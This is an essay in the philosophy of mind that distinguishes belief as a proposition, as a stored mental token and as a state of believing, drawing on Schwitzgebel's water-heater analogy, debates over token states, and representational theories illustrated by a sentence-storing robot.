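# Belief as a stored proposition and belief as the state of having it stored

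## Two ways of speaking about a belief, and the water heater

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude a person has toward anything she takes to be true. This usage is broader than the everyday one because it covers mundane beliefs, such as the belief that there is a coffee mug on the desk, as well as religious convictions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, meaning that each snail has both male and female organs. Kai then does not think about snails for days. While watching an internet video about molluscs with their ten-year-old daughter, Kai remembers the fact without trying to and tells her about it.

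Most people would say that Kai believed it all along. The phrase "Kai's belief" can refer to what Kai believes, that garden snails are hermaphrodites; to whatever trace the reading left in Kai's head; or to Kai's condition of believing, which began with the reading and was still going when the video started. Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, who wrote the encyclopedia article, once illustrated the difference by comparing a mind to a household water heater. The difference is easy to lose track of, and it matters when someone asks where a belief is, or whether a machine that stores a sentence thereby believes it.

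What Kai believes is a proposition. Philosophers generally take a proposition to be whatever a sentence expresses, so two sentences with the same meaning, such as the standard example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", express the same proposition. Similarly, Kai read the word "hermaphrodites" but tells the daughter about snails with male and female organs at the same time, which is roughly the same proposition in different words. Propositions are what can be true or false, and different people can believe the same one. People can also have different attitudes toward the same proposition. Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and somebody else may fear that it does. Belief, hope, doubt and similar states are therefore called "propositional attitudes", and we report them by naming a person, an attitude and a proposition.

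Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide propositions. One standard view identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it is true. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, so on this view they express the same proposition, and anyone who believes one believes the other, which seems absurd. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the view, replies that mathematical beliefs are about sentences, but few philosophers have followed him. On the main rival view, propositions have a structure more like that of a sentence.

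Philosophers also disagree about when two people share a belief. Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish, but Ani also thinks that whales are fish and Sanjay does not. An atomist holds that the two believe exactly the same thing about salmon. A holist holds that what someone believes depends on a wide range of her other beliefs, so two people rarely believe exactly the same thing. On this view, Kai and a professional malacologist have only similar beliefs about snails. Some philosophers willing to call belief a propositional attitude even think that propositions do not exist, according to an early draft of Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (2002) for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We can distinguish what Kai believes from Kai's believing it without settling any of these questions.

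The trace in Kai's head is a different sort of thing. It is a representation, an internal item or condition that stands for something, correctly or incorrectly, and its content is the proposition it expresses. Representations come as types and as tokens. If the word "snail" occurs twice on a page, the page contains one type, the word as a kind, and two tokens, the two patches of ink. Kai's trace is a token. If the daughter remembers what Kai tells her, she has a token of her own in her head. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a spreadsheet. Someone presses a key, and the computer "tokens" a sentence in machine language whose content, in English, is that cell A1 has the value 4. If someone presses the same key on the computer at the next desk, there are two tokens, and erasing one does not affect the other.

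Representations of different types can have the same content. A printed "Snow is white" and a printed "Schnee ist weiss", for example, are tokens of different sentences with the same content. So someone could know exactly what Kai's trace represents without knowing what kind of representation it is, or even whether it resembles a sentence (some philosophers think maps are the better model).

Kai's believing is a belief state, a condition that Kai is in, and is distinct from both the proposition and the trace. In *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) present the standard classification of belief as "a kind of cognitive relation between a thinker and a proposition", and such a relation requires a thinker.

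Belief states can be standing or occurrent. Kai has a standing belief about snails during the days when Kai is busy with other things. During the video the belief is occurrent, meaning that it is presently in mind. Schwitzgebel calls a standing belief "dispositional" and explains it with sentences like "Corina runs a six-minute mile". That sentence can be true while Corina is asleep, whereas "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. But it would be false if there were no conditions under which Corina would run a mile in six minutes. The early draft points out that English marks a similar difference with the verb "think". Eli can think that waking early is a healthy habit without pondering the matter, but if Xinyan is thinking about Beijing, then Beijing is on her mind now. "Standing" is probably the safer label, because "dispositional" also names a theory about what all belief consists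 in.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that some standing beliefs are easier to access than others and that different prompts bring up different ones. A video about molluscs is a good prompt for Kai, but a tax form would not be.

The distinction between standing and occurrent belief is separate from the one between the state and the token, because a standing belief is a state Kai is in, not the stored item itself. On the common picture of memory as a warehouse, Kai has a standing belief as long as a representation of the snail fact is stored in memory, and an occurrent one when Kai retrieves the representation to reason or plan with it. The token is present in both periods, but Kai uses it only in the second. On a rival view, believing something is just having certain dispositions. Kai's passing thought during the video may then be only a manifestation of the belief, and strictly speaking there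 are no occurrent beliefs. David Hume, by contrast, treated beliefs principally as occurrences.

### Schwitzgebel's passage

In the Summer 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, Schwitzgebel explains that when Kai learns a fact, Kai's memory may keep it for later recall, though strictly what the memory keeps is something that stands for the fact, such as a symbol. He then distinguishes two ways of speaking about belief. In one, a belief is "the fact or proposition represented, or the particular stored token" of it. In the other, which he calls more standard among philosophers, a belief is "the state of having such a fact or representation stored".

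Schwitzgebel adds in a parenthesis that people slide easily between these ways of speaking, though they are "importantly distinct". He contrasts the state of having hot water in one's water heater, of being "hot-water ready", with the stuff in the heater, "that particular mass of water, or water in general".

The two ways of speaking cover three things, because one way identifies a belief with either a stored proposition or a stored token. The description of the water also gives two alternatives, a particular mass of water or water in general. This suggests that being hot-water ready corresponds to the belief state, the particular mass of water to the stored token, and water in general to the proposition. Schwitzgebel does not spell out this mapping. It is an interpretation that matches the items by meaning rather than by order, since he puts the general item first when he describes the belief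 and last when he describes the heater.

The analogy fits the state well, the token fairly well and the proposition rather loosely. A particular mass of water is an instance of water, whereas a stored token is an instance of a type of representation and expresses a proposition. The phrase "token of that fact or proposition" treats these two relations as one. That does little harm in a passing remark, but the relations differ, since the snow sentences are of different types and express the same proposition. One could therefore take "water in general" to correspond to the type of representation instead, and leave the proposition with no counterpart in the heater. The contrast between the state and the stuff holds on either reading.

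The word "fact" also needs care, because a belief can be false. If Kai had misread the page and concluded that garden snails have separate sexes, there would have been no such fact to store, but there would still have been a proposition for Kai to believe, a token with that content, and a state of believing it.

### What the comparison gets right, and where it breaks

Suppose a house has a 150-litre hot water tank, and its owners never use so much at once that it runs cold. As they wash dishes and take showers, cold water replaces the hot water they use, and the heater warms it. After a week, practically all the water that was in the tank on Monday has gone down the drain, but the house has been hot-water ready the whole time. If the readiness were that particular water, it would have gone down the drain too. The water also has a volume and a weight, but it makes no sense to ask how many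 litres the readiness takes up. So the readiness is distinct from the water, however closely it depends on it.

The same reasoning may apply to Kai. If Kai's brain laid down a fresh trace each time the snail fact came up and let the old one decay, Kai could go on believing the same thing throughout. Whether brains do this is an empirical question that the water heater comparison can't settle, but a current proposal in cognitive science separates token from state in much the same way. In what Mandelbaum and Ballarini call fragmented models, a person's beliefs sit in distinct stores, and updating one belief need not change any other, even a logically related one. A person may then have redundant copies of a single belief, each in a different fragment and with different associations. Kai might have two tokens of the snail proposition, one stored with what Kai knows about gardening and the other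 with memories of that evening in front of the video. Kai would still have only one belief state, since losing either token would leave Kai believing that garden snails are hermaphrodites.

Fragmentation has a rival, the "web of belief" model, which places everything a person believes in a single interconnected structure where a change to any belief can change the shape of the whole. The existence of redundant copies is not established, but the argument requires only that the fragmented model be coherent. If it is, counting someone's tokens and counting her belief states are different tasks that can give different results.

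If the power is cut overnight, the same water is in the tank the next morning, but the house is no longer hot-water ready, because the water must be hot and the pipes must connect it to the taps. Likewise, a system can contain information that it does not believe. A house with a tankless heater, which warms water only as it flows, is ready for a hot shower with no hot water stored. Some philosophers similarly think that a person can believe something with nothing stored that has that content. This second case shows a slight inconsistency in Schwitzgebel's wording. He describes the state both as having hot water in one's heater and as being "hot-water ready", but the tankless house fits only the second description. His definition of belief follows the first, since it says that believing is the state of having a representation stored. Whether believing is a state of that kind is a substantive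 question, and the comparison assumes that it is.

The worst mismatch is that Kai's token has content and so can be false, while the water in a tank represents nothing and cannot be false. If biologists had been wrong about garden snails, the token would be false even if nothing inside Kai's head were different. The nearest thing to the token in the boiler cupboard is the temperature gauge, which represents the water's temperature and can be wrong, as when it reads 60 degrees and the water is at 40.

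So the water heater comparison models storage but leaves out representation, which is a bigger omission than it may seem. A house has only one state of hot-water readiness, even with a bigger tank. Kai has an enormous number of belief states, and only their content distinguishes the one about snails from the one about the coffee mug.

There is also a smaller mismatch if we extend the comparison to standing and occurrent belief, with the full tank as the standing belief and the running tap as the occurrent one. Hot water leaves the tank when the tap runs, but Kai still has the snail fact in memory after recalling it and telling the daughter. Schwitzgebel never takes the comparison that far.

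### The wording from draft to current text

The water heater is missing from both the early draft of the article and the current version. The draft, on Schwitzgebel's university site, is dated 30 October 2002 in its header, though its file name suggests 27 September 2003. In it Schwitzgebel describes a fact going into memory and adds only that to possess a belief is to have something stored in the mind in this way, without mentioning a second way of speaking or the heater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first published the article on 14 August 2006, and the whole passage is in place by the Summer 2007 edition. The Spring 2009 and Winter 2012 editions have the same text. An undated copy, whose bibliography suggests 2014 or 2015, still contains both the comparison and the remark about which way of speaking is more standard.

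Kai and the snails do not appear with the water heater in any of these versions. Kai reads about Pluto in all of them, but what Kai learns changes slightly. In the draft, Kai learns that "many astronomers" no longer classify Pluto as a planet. In the editions from 2007 to 2012 it is "some astronomers", and in the later copy it is just "astronomers". These are three different propositions, so strictly speaking Kai does not acquire the same belief in all the versions.

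The current text, which dates from a revision of 15 November 2023, includes the snails and keeps the two ways of speaking almost word for word. It omits the heater and the remark that philosophers more often mean the state. Schwitzgebel must have cut both after the mid-2010s copy, in or before that revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's log of changes, *New in this Archive* (2023), lists the revision's changes to the main text and bibliography without explanation.

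The cut to the remark probably matters more to a reader than the other cut. Readers of the older text learned which sense to expect from a philosopher, but readers of the current text have to work it out from usage, which is mixed even within a single article. Schwitzgebel still opens by describing a propositional attitude as a mental state, which favours the state reading. Yet soon after the passage on the two ways of speaking, he suggests that Kai's remark to the daughter was caused by Kai's belief about garden snails, "or their possession of that belief", and a belief that one possesses sounds more like the thing stored than the state of storing it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini begin by calling belief an attitude, but a few pages later they write of a person having several copies of a belief. These must be copies of the token, since a person can't have several copies of an attitude.

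## Which properties belong to the proposition, the token and the state

A man sees that it is sunny outside and decides not to wear a coat. We can say that his belief is true, that it is rational, and that it helped to cause his decision. In *Direct and Indirect Belief*, Brown (1992) points out that these remarks are about two different things. What the man believes, that it is sunny, is true. His believing it is rational and helped to cause his decision. Brown calls what someone believes an object of belief and the believing a belief state, and he compares them to a cow and somebody's seeing the cow. The cow's weight, for example, is not a property of the seeing.

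Brown's observation can serve as a test for any remark about "a belief". The test is to replace the word with "what she believes", then with "her believing it", and see which version makes sense. "What Kai believes is true" makes sense, but "Kai's believing it is true" does not. If Kai has believed that garden snails are hermaphrodites since reading it eleven days ago, Kai's believing it has lasted eleven days, but what Kai believes is not eleven days old.

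The test has only two outcomes, but a remark might also be about the trace in Kai's head, so the table has a column for the trace.

| Property | Proposition | Stored token | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being true | Yes | Yes, through its content | Disputed |
| Being shared by two people | Yes | No, each has her own | Yes, in that both can be in the same state |
| Having a location | No | Yes | Only in the sense that the believer has one |
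| Beginning at a time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Being justified | No | No | Yes |
| Causing an action | No | Yes, if such tokens guide action | Yes, on most views |
| Being countable | Yes, given a rule for telling propositions apart | Yes | Disputed |

The proposition's column follows the view of Gottlob Frege and, for a time, Bertrand Russell. On this view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, a sentence or a belief is true because of the proposition it expresses or has as its object. Frege concluded that propositions are abstract, meaning that they exist outside space and time, because we can believe the same proposition Galileo did centuries ago. Most philosophers assume that abstract things have no effects, so a proposition can be true and shared but cannot make anyone leave a coat in the cupboard. By 1918 Russell had decided that there were no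 such "curious shadowy things", but the column still fairly describes what propositions would have to be like.

Justification belongs to the state because two people can believe the same proposition with different support. If Kai believes a claim about the snails from reading a good textbook, and a neighbour believes it because of a dream, Kai's belief is justified and the neighbour's isn't. Justification doesn't belong to the token either. A printed sentence may be well supported by evidence, but the ink isn't reasonable or unreasonable, and neither is a trace in the brain.

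The Oxford philosopher P. M. S. Hacker thinks the first column has the wrong heading. He argues in *Of the Ontology of Belief* that what Kai believes may be exactly what somebody else fears, and that to fear that war will break out is not to fear a proposition. He adds that small children and some animals also believe that things are so, but only language users can believe propositions. Brown takes the opposite view because, when someone asks what John believes, we can answer "that fluoridation is a communist plot", which seems to name something. Hacker's point about fear is not decisive, because "fear" may change its meaning when a noun follows it, so that fearing a proposition would be like fearing a dog. Even if he is right, being true and being shared are still properties of what someone believes, whatever we call it.

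Brown's notion of a belief state is narrower than the table's, because it includes only facts about the believer herself. He uses an example from Tyler Burge to show what this leaves out. A man whom Brown names Art has a pain in his thigh and says "I have arthritis in my thigh". He is mistaken, since arthritis affects only joints, but he does seem to believe it. The example then adds an imaginary second man, who is exactly like Art in every internal respect but whose community uses "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments. He says the same words but believes something else. In Brown's sense, the two men are in the same belief state and have different objects of belief. In the ordinary sense, only Art is in the state of believing that he has arthritis in his thigh. Most of the dispute about belief states concerns the ordinary sense.

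It is harder to say how many belief states a person has. Brown describes a view he calls particularism, on which each thing a person believes has its own partial belief state, and another, holism, on which she has only one total state that can't be divided into parts. An intermediate view gives a partial state to each belief whose content is explicitly represented, but not to the obvious consequences of those beliefs, which are still beliefs. Brown doesn't choose between these views. Hacker asks whether someone who believes that a book cover is red, and therefore that it isn't green, blue or yellow, is in one state or four. Counting the propositions would not tell us how many states there are.

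### Whether a believing is a particular thing

The trouble with counting comes from a question about what sort of thing a state is. Philosophers distinguish particulars, such as the chair by the window, from universals, such as being a chair, which many things can share. Events can be particulars too. If a woman crosses the same avenue twice in a day, there are two particular crossings of one type. Many philosophers of mind talk about belief in the same way. They hold that besides Kai and the property of believing that garden snails are hermaphrodites, there is Kai's own believing, a "token state". A token state is a particular case of believing, whereas a stored token is a particular representation. Steward (2000), in *The Ontology of Mind*, argues that treating states as particular, event-like entities was a serious mistake and that philosophers should abandon the category of token state.

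The category became popular largely because of Donald Davidson. He wanted to hold that the mind has physical effects, that all causation is physical, and that mental kinds do not reduce to physical kinds. Many philosophers accept the last claim because creatures with very different insides could share a kind of thought. The three claims seem to conflict, because if a decision moves an arm, and only physical things move arms, the decision must be physical. Davidson resolved this by identifying each individual mental event with an individual physical event, without identifying the kinds. McGinn's *Mental Ontology* compares this to the way every coloured object is identical with a shaped object, though no colour is a shape.

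The comparison also shows why Davidson's solution needs particulars. A red ball is both coloured and round because the ball, which is distinct from its redness and its roundness, has both properties. Without the ball we would have only the two properties, which are not identical. Schneider, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity*, describes the wider position that developed around this idea: all particulars are physical or fully composed of physical particulars, but mental properties are not reducible to physical ones. Davidson's thesis was about events. To extend it to beliefs, we need something that is related to believing as the ball is related to redness, and a token state is supposed to be that thing.

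Marcus argues in *Why There Are No Token States* that token states do not exist. His case has four parts, each meant to show that states lack something events and objects have.

Marcus begins with the grammar of verbs. If Jones was crossing the street, it doesn't follow that he crossed it, because something may have stopped him halfway. But if Jones was ever believing that the end was nigh, then he believed it, since believing is not something one finishes. The grammar reflects a difference in how states and events relate to time. If Jones believes something for a year, he believes it in every minute of that year, whereas the first ten seconds of a thirty-second crossing are not a crossing. So we ask how many times Jones crossed the street, but how long he has believed that the end was nigh. Since particulars can be counted, Marcus concludes that states are not particulars.

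Marcus argues that when we seem to count states, we are counting events. If someone asks how many times your hair has been blond, you count the occasions when you dyed it. Similarly, if someone asks how many times you have wanted to punch a colleague, you count the moments when you pictured doing it. But a person who wants to throw the punch only because somebody is paying him may never have pictured it.

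Marcus's next argument is about persistence. A woman may wonder whether her kidneys are the same ones she had as a baby, and we know what would make the answer yes or no. But suppose someone grants that Jones has always believed that Nixon was a genius, and wonders whether Jones's present belief is numerically the same one he had last year or a perfect replacement. It is hard to know what this person is asking. According to Marcus, object-types such as "kidney" and "river" come with a principle of identity, a rule for when something at one time is the same kidney or river as something at another. "Believes that Nixon was a genius" is instead like "red", which comes with a rule for whether a thing is red but none for whether it is the same red thing as before.

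Marcus then considers absences. We can sensibly ask how many cupcakes are in a box, but not how many cupcake-absences are in it. With a state, we can ask both how long a table has been red and how long it has not been red. Marcus claims only that we can ask the same questions about a state and its absence, which we can't do for an object or an event. He doesn't claim that not being red is itself a state.

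The last argument is about nouns formed from verbs. "Jones crossed the avenue three times" becomes "there were three crossings of the avenue by Jones", but "Jones hates Smith" becomes "there was hatred of Smith by Jones", with no article or number before "hatred". "Hatred" is a mass noun here, like "water", so there can be much or little hatred but not three hatreds.

The argument about nouns looks weak by itself, because "water" is also a mass noun, yet the water in a given tank is a particular. Marcus replies that anyone who counts portions has changed the subject from stuff to objects. That may be right, but then we cannot tell from the grammar of "hatred" whether hatred has portions. The argument from persistence is much better, because it identifies something that a particular needs and a state seems to lack. It also explains why the other questions sound odd.

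Marcus also responds to the objection that we can count beliefs, for example by asking how many beliefs that Nixon was a genius are at the table when Jones has dinner with his friends. He says we can ask this, but we answer by counting the people who believe it. On his view, several people are in the same state, just as several chairs may be red, and there is no "believing" in addition to the people and the property they share.

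Steward reaches a similar conclusion mainly through the theory of causation. Marcus reports that her chief target is what she calls the "network model", on which individual states must be among the items that combine to produce effects. He adds that she, unlike him, allows for tokens that are not particulars, but he doesn't think this difference goes deep. In a later paper, Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, argues that nothing truly occurrent can be a state, because states obtain over time and do not occur. If so, Kai's remembering the snail fact during the video is an event, which we can date and count, while the belief Kai had held for days is a state. Marcus's argument leaves the remembering alone, since he accepts that there are particular mental events. (He argues elsewhere that these are not identical with physical events either.)

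### The best reply for token states

Some philosophers find it obvious that there are token states because we mention them whenever we give causes. For example, Jones's belief that Nixon was a genius upset Jones's mother, but Smith's belief that Nixon was a genius did not. Marcus compares this with a man whose fair complexion leads to sunburn. His own complexion explains the sunburn, not his neighbour's, but nobody infers that a complexion is a thing in addition to the man. He burns easily because he has the property of being fair. Similarly, Jones upset his mother because he had the property of believing that Nixon was a genius.

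Another reply is that grammar is a poor guide to what exists. Antony Galton, whose work on verbs Marcus uses, holds that "Jane was swimming" and "Jane had a swim" may report the same situation, once as a state of affairs and once as an event. So perhaps beliefs have identity conditions that we could discover, even though ordinary speech supplies none. Marcus asks which science would discover them, and what learning that Jones's belief was a replacement would explain.

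One possible reply is that psychologists might discover whether a person's memory trace for a fact persists for years or the brain keeps making new ones, and either finding might explain a good deal about forgetting. But this would be a discovery about stored tokens, which can be replaced, like the water in the heater, while the state continues. So the reply supports particulars in the head but doesn't show that the belief state is one of them. Tałasiewicz (2022), in *Files are mental particulars*, defends the existence of one such particular, the mental file, which is roughly a folder in which a thinker keeps information about one object. The paper's opponents are philosophers who think that relations among contents can serve the same purpose. Someone could accept mental files and still agree with Marcus about states.

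The best reply, I suspect most metaphysicians would say, appeals to tropes.

A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as this car's whiteness as opposed to the whiteness of the car next to it. Treating believing as a trope has some appeal, because Kai could stop believing the snail fact tomorrow while the daughter continued. It is therefore natural to think of Kai's believing and the daughter's as two things, each of which lasts as long as its owner goes on believing.

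Marcus objects that the identity problem returns for tropes. Over a single day, a white car might have one persisting whiteness, a new one at every moment, or two that take turns, and nothing could decide between these descriptions. A defender can answer that a trope lasts as long as its bearer has the property without a break. This is a rule of identity, though it looks like a stipulation. More seriously, tropes do not give Davidson's followers what they want. An instance of whiteness can't be an instance of blueness, because the colours differ. By the same reasoning, an instance of a mental property can't be an instance of a physical property unless the properties are identical, and Davidson had given up that claim. Marcus makes the same objection to the suggestion that token states are facts. A physicalist could insist that one instance may belong to two properties. Marcus calls this a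 desperate measure, but he admits that he is reporting his failure to understand it and postpones a fuller discussion. So token states may be tropes, but it is not clear that tropes could serve the purpose for which philosophers wanted token states.

### Facts as causes

If there are no token states, we need another account of how beliefs make a difference to what people do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view, largely thanks to Davidson, is that they do so as causes. In his half of Boden and Mellor's *What Is Computational Psychology?* (1984), D. H. Mellor offered an alternative account that treats beliefs as causes without requiring inner particulars.

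Mellor holds that causes and effects are primarily facts, and that the basic form of a causal statement is "Q because P", with a whole sentence on each side, rather than "this thing caused that thing". In "she left because she believed it", the two sentences are "she left" and "she believed it". Both are about her, and neither refers to an item inside her. For the causal statement to be true, both sentences must be true, and neither may follow logically from the other. Her leaving must also have been more probable, in the circumstances, than if she had not believed it. If she was certain to leave anyway to catch a train, the causal statement is false even though she left and believed it.

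Davidson argued against any view like this. If a connective such as "because" gave the form of causal statements, he claimed, it would have to be truth-functional, so the truth of the whole statement would depend only on whether its parts are true. "She left because snow is white" would then be as good as any other causal statement. Mellor replies that the argument assumes we can swap two descriptions of the same thing inside a "because" sentence without affecting its truth. Suppose the second take of a scene was the best take because the first was only the rehearsal. The best take and the second take are the same take, but replacing "the best take" with "the second take" gives "the second take was the second take because the first was only the rehearsal", which is false.

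A follower of Davidson could say that "because" sentences give explanations, while causation holds between events however we describe them. Mellor accepts that some statements of the form "this caused that" are true, but he thinks "because" statements are more basic. Who is right may not matter much for belief, since Davidson's follower can also say that the woman's *coming* to believe it was an event that caused her to leave, and that her believing it explains why she left. The word "because" doesn't commit us to a particular called her belief state on either account.

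Mellor goes further and says that the token of a person's beliefs is the whole person. He uses "token" for whatever embodies an attitude, not for a stored representation. When he sees a rainbow and infers that it is raining, the fact that he believes there is a rainbow causes the fact that he believes it is raining, and these two facts needn't involve two objects. He accepts that light enters his eyes and that changes in his nerves lead to his new belief. But he says that none of these changes is his change of belief, just as the opening of a car's carburettor is not the car's acceleration.

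### Four assumptions, and ten objections

David Hunter, a philosopher who draws heavily on Marcus, lists four assumptions that together turn belief states into objects inside a person: that they are particulars, that they are true or false, that we attend to them when we reflect and act on them when we infer, and that they have causes and effects of their own. He thinks this picture leaves the believer with nothing to do except look after her beliefs, as she might look after a bicycle. Matthew Boyle and Pamela Hieronymi share the worry and conclude that believing is an act or activity. Hunter replies that it can be a state, as long as it is a state that a person is in and not an entity inside her.

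Hunter's favourite comparison is between believing and owning. If Sarah owns twenty books, she has twenty possessions, but it would be strange to ask whether she has twenty "ownings", or whether her owning *War and Peace* today is the same owning as yesterday's. When she reorganises her possessions, she moves books and pays no attention to her ownings of them. Likewise, Hunter says, someone who thinks over what she believes attends to how things are, not to states in her head. The comparison seems right for ordinary reflection, though a person in therapy may well attend to the fact that she believes something.

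Hunter also denies that a state of believing is true or false. A mass of seven kilograms is the mass it is because of the number seven, and seven is odd, but the mass isn't odd. Similarly, believing that snails are hermaphrodites is the state it is because of a proposition, but the state need not be true even if the proposition is. The usual argument that such states are true or false is that we can't say "John's belief is true, though what he believes is false". Brown's distinction explains this just as well, since "John's belief" there naturally refers to what John believes. Hunter prefers to say that the person is right or wrong. He also wants to deny that any inner entity is true or false, but his argument doesn't show this, because a stored token is not a property of a person. It is more like a written sentence, which can be true.

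Hunter and Mellor disagree about the fourth assumption. Hunter says that a pianist's ability to play "Hey Jude" does not cause her to play it; she exercises the ability in playing it. He also denies that believing is itself an ability, and compares it to being in London, which gives a man no new ability to walk but puts him in a position to walk down Regent Street. Similarly, someone who believes that the streetcar stops at Garden Avenue is in a position to go there *because* it stops there. Mellor can reply that being in London may be part of why the man walked down Regent Street, which would make it a cause in Mellor's sense. They agree that no inner particular pushes the believer to act, and disagree partly about how strictly to use the word "cause".

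Hacker would reject the idea that believing is a mental state. His model of a mental state is a mood or a spell of concentration. Such states have what Ludwig Wittgenstein called "genuine duration", in that sleep ends them and a telephone call may interrupt them. They come in degrees, can exhaust us, and often show in the face. Believing has none of these features. Nobody is tired of believing that Paris is in France, and saying that you believe it would not answer a friend who asks what state of mind you are in. When we are unsure whether we believe something, we look at the evidence for it rather than at ourselves, as we would if we were unsure whether we were depressed.

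Most of Hacker's ten objections are good observations about English. They show that believing is not much like being cheerful, but few of the philosophers he criticises thought it was. Anyone who distinguishes standing beliefs from occurrent ones already accepts that people still believe things while asleep. Hacker says that philosophers stretch the word "state" too far, since a lawn may be green without being "in a green state". That would count against Marcus's usage too, but Marcus could say "property" instead and keep his argument.

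Two of the objections go beyond vocabulary. One is that there are no clear criteria for counting beliefs, which supports Marcus. The other is that if Kai believes something, Kai must be either right or wrong, whereas this doesn't follow if Kai is cheerful. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that believing is not a state, because we should expect it if believing relates Kai to something true or false. Hacker also denies that believing is a disposition, and ends by doubting that it belongs to any useful category. His objections are best read as a warning against picturing believing as something that goes on inside us.

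### What an item in the head can be

If Marcus is right that Kai's believing is a property of Kai, then no item located in Kai's brain is Kai's belief state, because such an item is a particular and the state is not. The item could still be a stored token with the snail proposition as its content, and it could be among the causes of what Kai says to the daughter. If a surgeon removed it and Kai no longer believed that garden snails are hermaphrodites, we would learn only that Kai's believing had depended on it. A car likewise stops accelerating if someone removes its carburettor, although the acceleration was not located there.

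The distinction does not depend entirely on Marcus. If belief states are tropes, Kai's believing is a particular, but it may still outlast the trace. If the belief state were identical to the trace, Kai would get a new belief state whenever the brain made a new trace, even though Kai never stopped believing that garden snails are hermaphrodites.

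## How representational theories connect the token to the state

Kai's belief state is distinct from the trace in Kai's head, but the two must be connected, since Kai would hardly have gone on believing that garden snails are hermaphrodites if reading about them had left no trace. Representationalists account for the connection by holding that, in central cases, believing something consists in having a representation of it that plays the right role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this picture.

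An older analysis of belief leaves out the stored trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* attributes the term "propositional attitude" to Bertrand Russell, who preferred to analyse belief as a relation between a person and a proposition. On this analysis, John's belief that Paris is north of London consists only in his bearing this relation to that proposition. Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, finds this puzzling because propositions are abstract, and it is hard to see how a purely physical organism could be related to one in a way that affects its behaviour. Representationalists address the puzzle by placing something physical between the person and the proposition.

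Aydede credits the resulting analysis to Hartry Field's paper "Mental Representation" (1978) and Jerry Fodor's book *Psychosemantics* (1987). In slightly simplified notation, it goes:

According to representational theories, a subject S believes that p if and only if S stands in the belief relation to a representation that means that p.

On representational theories, S believes that p when (a) S bears the belief relation to a token r in S's head, and (b) r means that p. If Kai believes that garden snails are hermaphrodites, then S is Kai and p is "garden snails are hermaphrodites". The belief relation is whatever psychological relation people bear to the representations that give them beliefs, as opposed to those that give them hopes or desires. To analyse desire, we replace the belief relation in (a) with a desire relation and leave (b) unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's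 *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* add that no two attitudes share a relation.

The belief relation holds between S and the token r, and the belief state is S's standing in that relation to r. Being a landlord is similar. A woman is a landlord if somebody rents a home from her. Her tenant has a height and a weight, but her being a landlord has neither. If one tenant replaces another without a gap between leases, she is a landlord throughout. Similarly, the words "there is a representation r" require Kai to have some token with the right meaning, but not the same token from week to week. If Kai has two such tokens and loses one, the condition still holds. So the analysis agrees with what the water heater suggested about replacement and redundant copies. It is also compatible with Marcus's claim that believing is a property of the believer, since being a landlord is a property of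 the woman, though she has it only because of her relation to someone else.

The two clauses need separate theories. In Burge's arthritis example, Art and his imaginary counterpart have exactly similar tokens and use them in the same ways, so they are alike in (a), but they differ in (b) because their communities use the word "arthritis" differently. A scientist who examined only the two brains could find r in each and work out that each man stood in the belief relation to it, and still not know what either believed.

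Aydede describes belief, on this analysis, as a three-way relation among a person, a mental symbol and a proposition. He then says that, in an obvious sense, what the person believes is the symbol, and that she believes the proposition only derivatively. This is awkward because Kai and the daughter believe the same thing but have separate tokens, so what they both believe can't be a token. It seems better to say that Kai believes the proposition by having the token.

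### The robot and the water sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary robot that behaves much like a human being and works by manipulating sentences in machine language. The robot stores a sentence that translates into English as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When somebody asks which elements water is made of, the robot retrieves this sentence, combines it with others (presumably including one that means H stands for hydrogen), and answers correctly.

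Having the sentence "water is H2O" in memory is not enough for the robot to believe that water is H2O. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, imagines that we look inside a man's head and find a tiny screen covered with English sentences. If the sentences were the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would take them for a record of his beliefs. Suppose instead that the screen lists exactly what he believes and stays up to date. When an elephant comes into view, "there is an elephant in front of me" appears, and when the elephant leaves, the sentence disappears. Even then, if a surgeon could remove the screen without affecting anything the man thought or did, the sentences would be only a by-product of his beliefs.

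So Stich adds a device that scans the screen. When it finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", it adds "Sven loves pasta". To test whether the displayed sentences contribute to the man's inferences, we could cover up "Sven is an Italian" and see whether "Sven loves pasta" still appears. If the sentences pass such tests and also guide his practical reasoning, Stich thinks we could safely conclude that beliefs are relations between people and internal sentences.

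The robot's sentence must meet similar conditions. According to the encyclopedia, it must be suited to relevant inferences and ready for use when the robot deliberates about how to get what it wants. For example, the robot should be able to infer that a glass of water contains hydrogen. If it needs hydrogen, it should be inclined to consider water as a source. If an engineer deleted the sentence and all its copies, the robot should stop doing these things, unless it could work out the formula again. The sentence doesn't have to be in use at the moment, so the robot can have a standing belief about water while sweeping the floor.

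The same sentence could instead be part of a supposition. If a chemistry exercise told the robot to assume that water is H2O, it might draw many of the same conclusions as before, but it would not act on them and would discard them when the exercise ended. A sentence can also be part of a desire. A robot that wants a full bucket and believes that the bucket is full turns the tap off. If it has the sentence "The bucket is full" only as a desire, and believes that the bucket is half empty, it turns the tap on. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, so the difference must be in the robot's relation to it.

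The shape of a sentence doesn't settle what it means. Stich imagines that Otto, who speaks only German, has a screen in his head that displays "It's raining" whenever it begins to snow around him. The screen also displays "Rain is white", and Otto expresses the belief displayed as "It's raining" by saying "Es schneit" ("It's snowing"). Otto clearly believes that it is snowing, even though the words on his screen are "It's raining".

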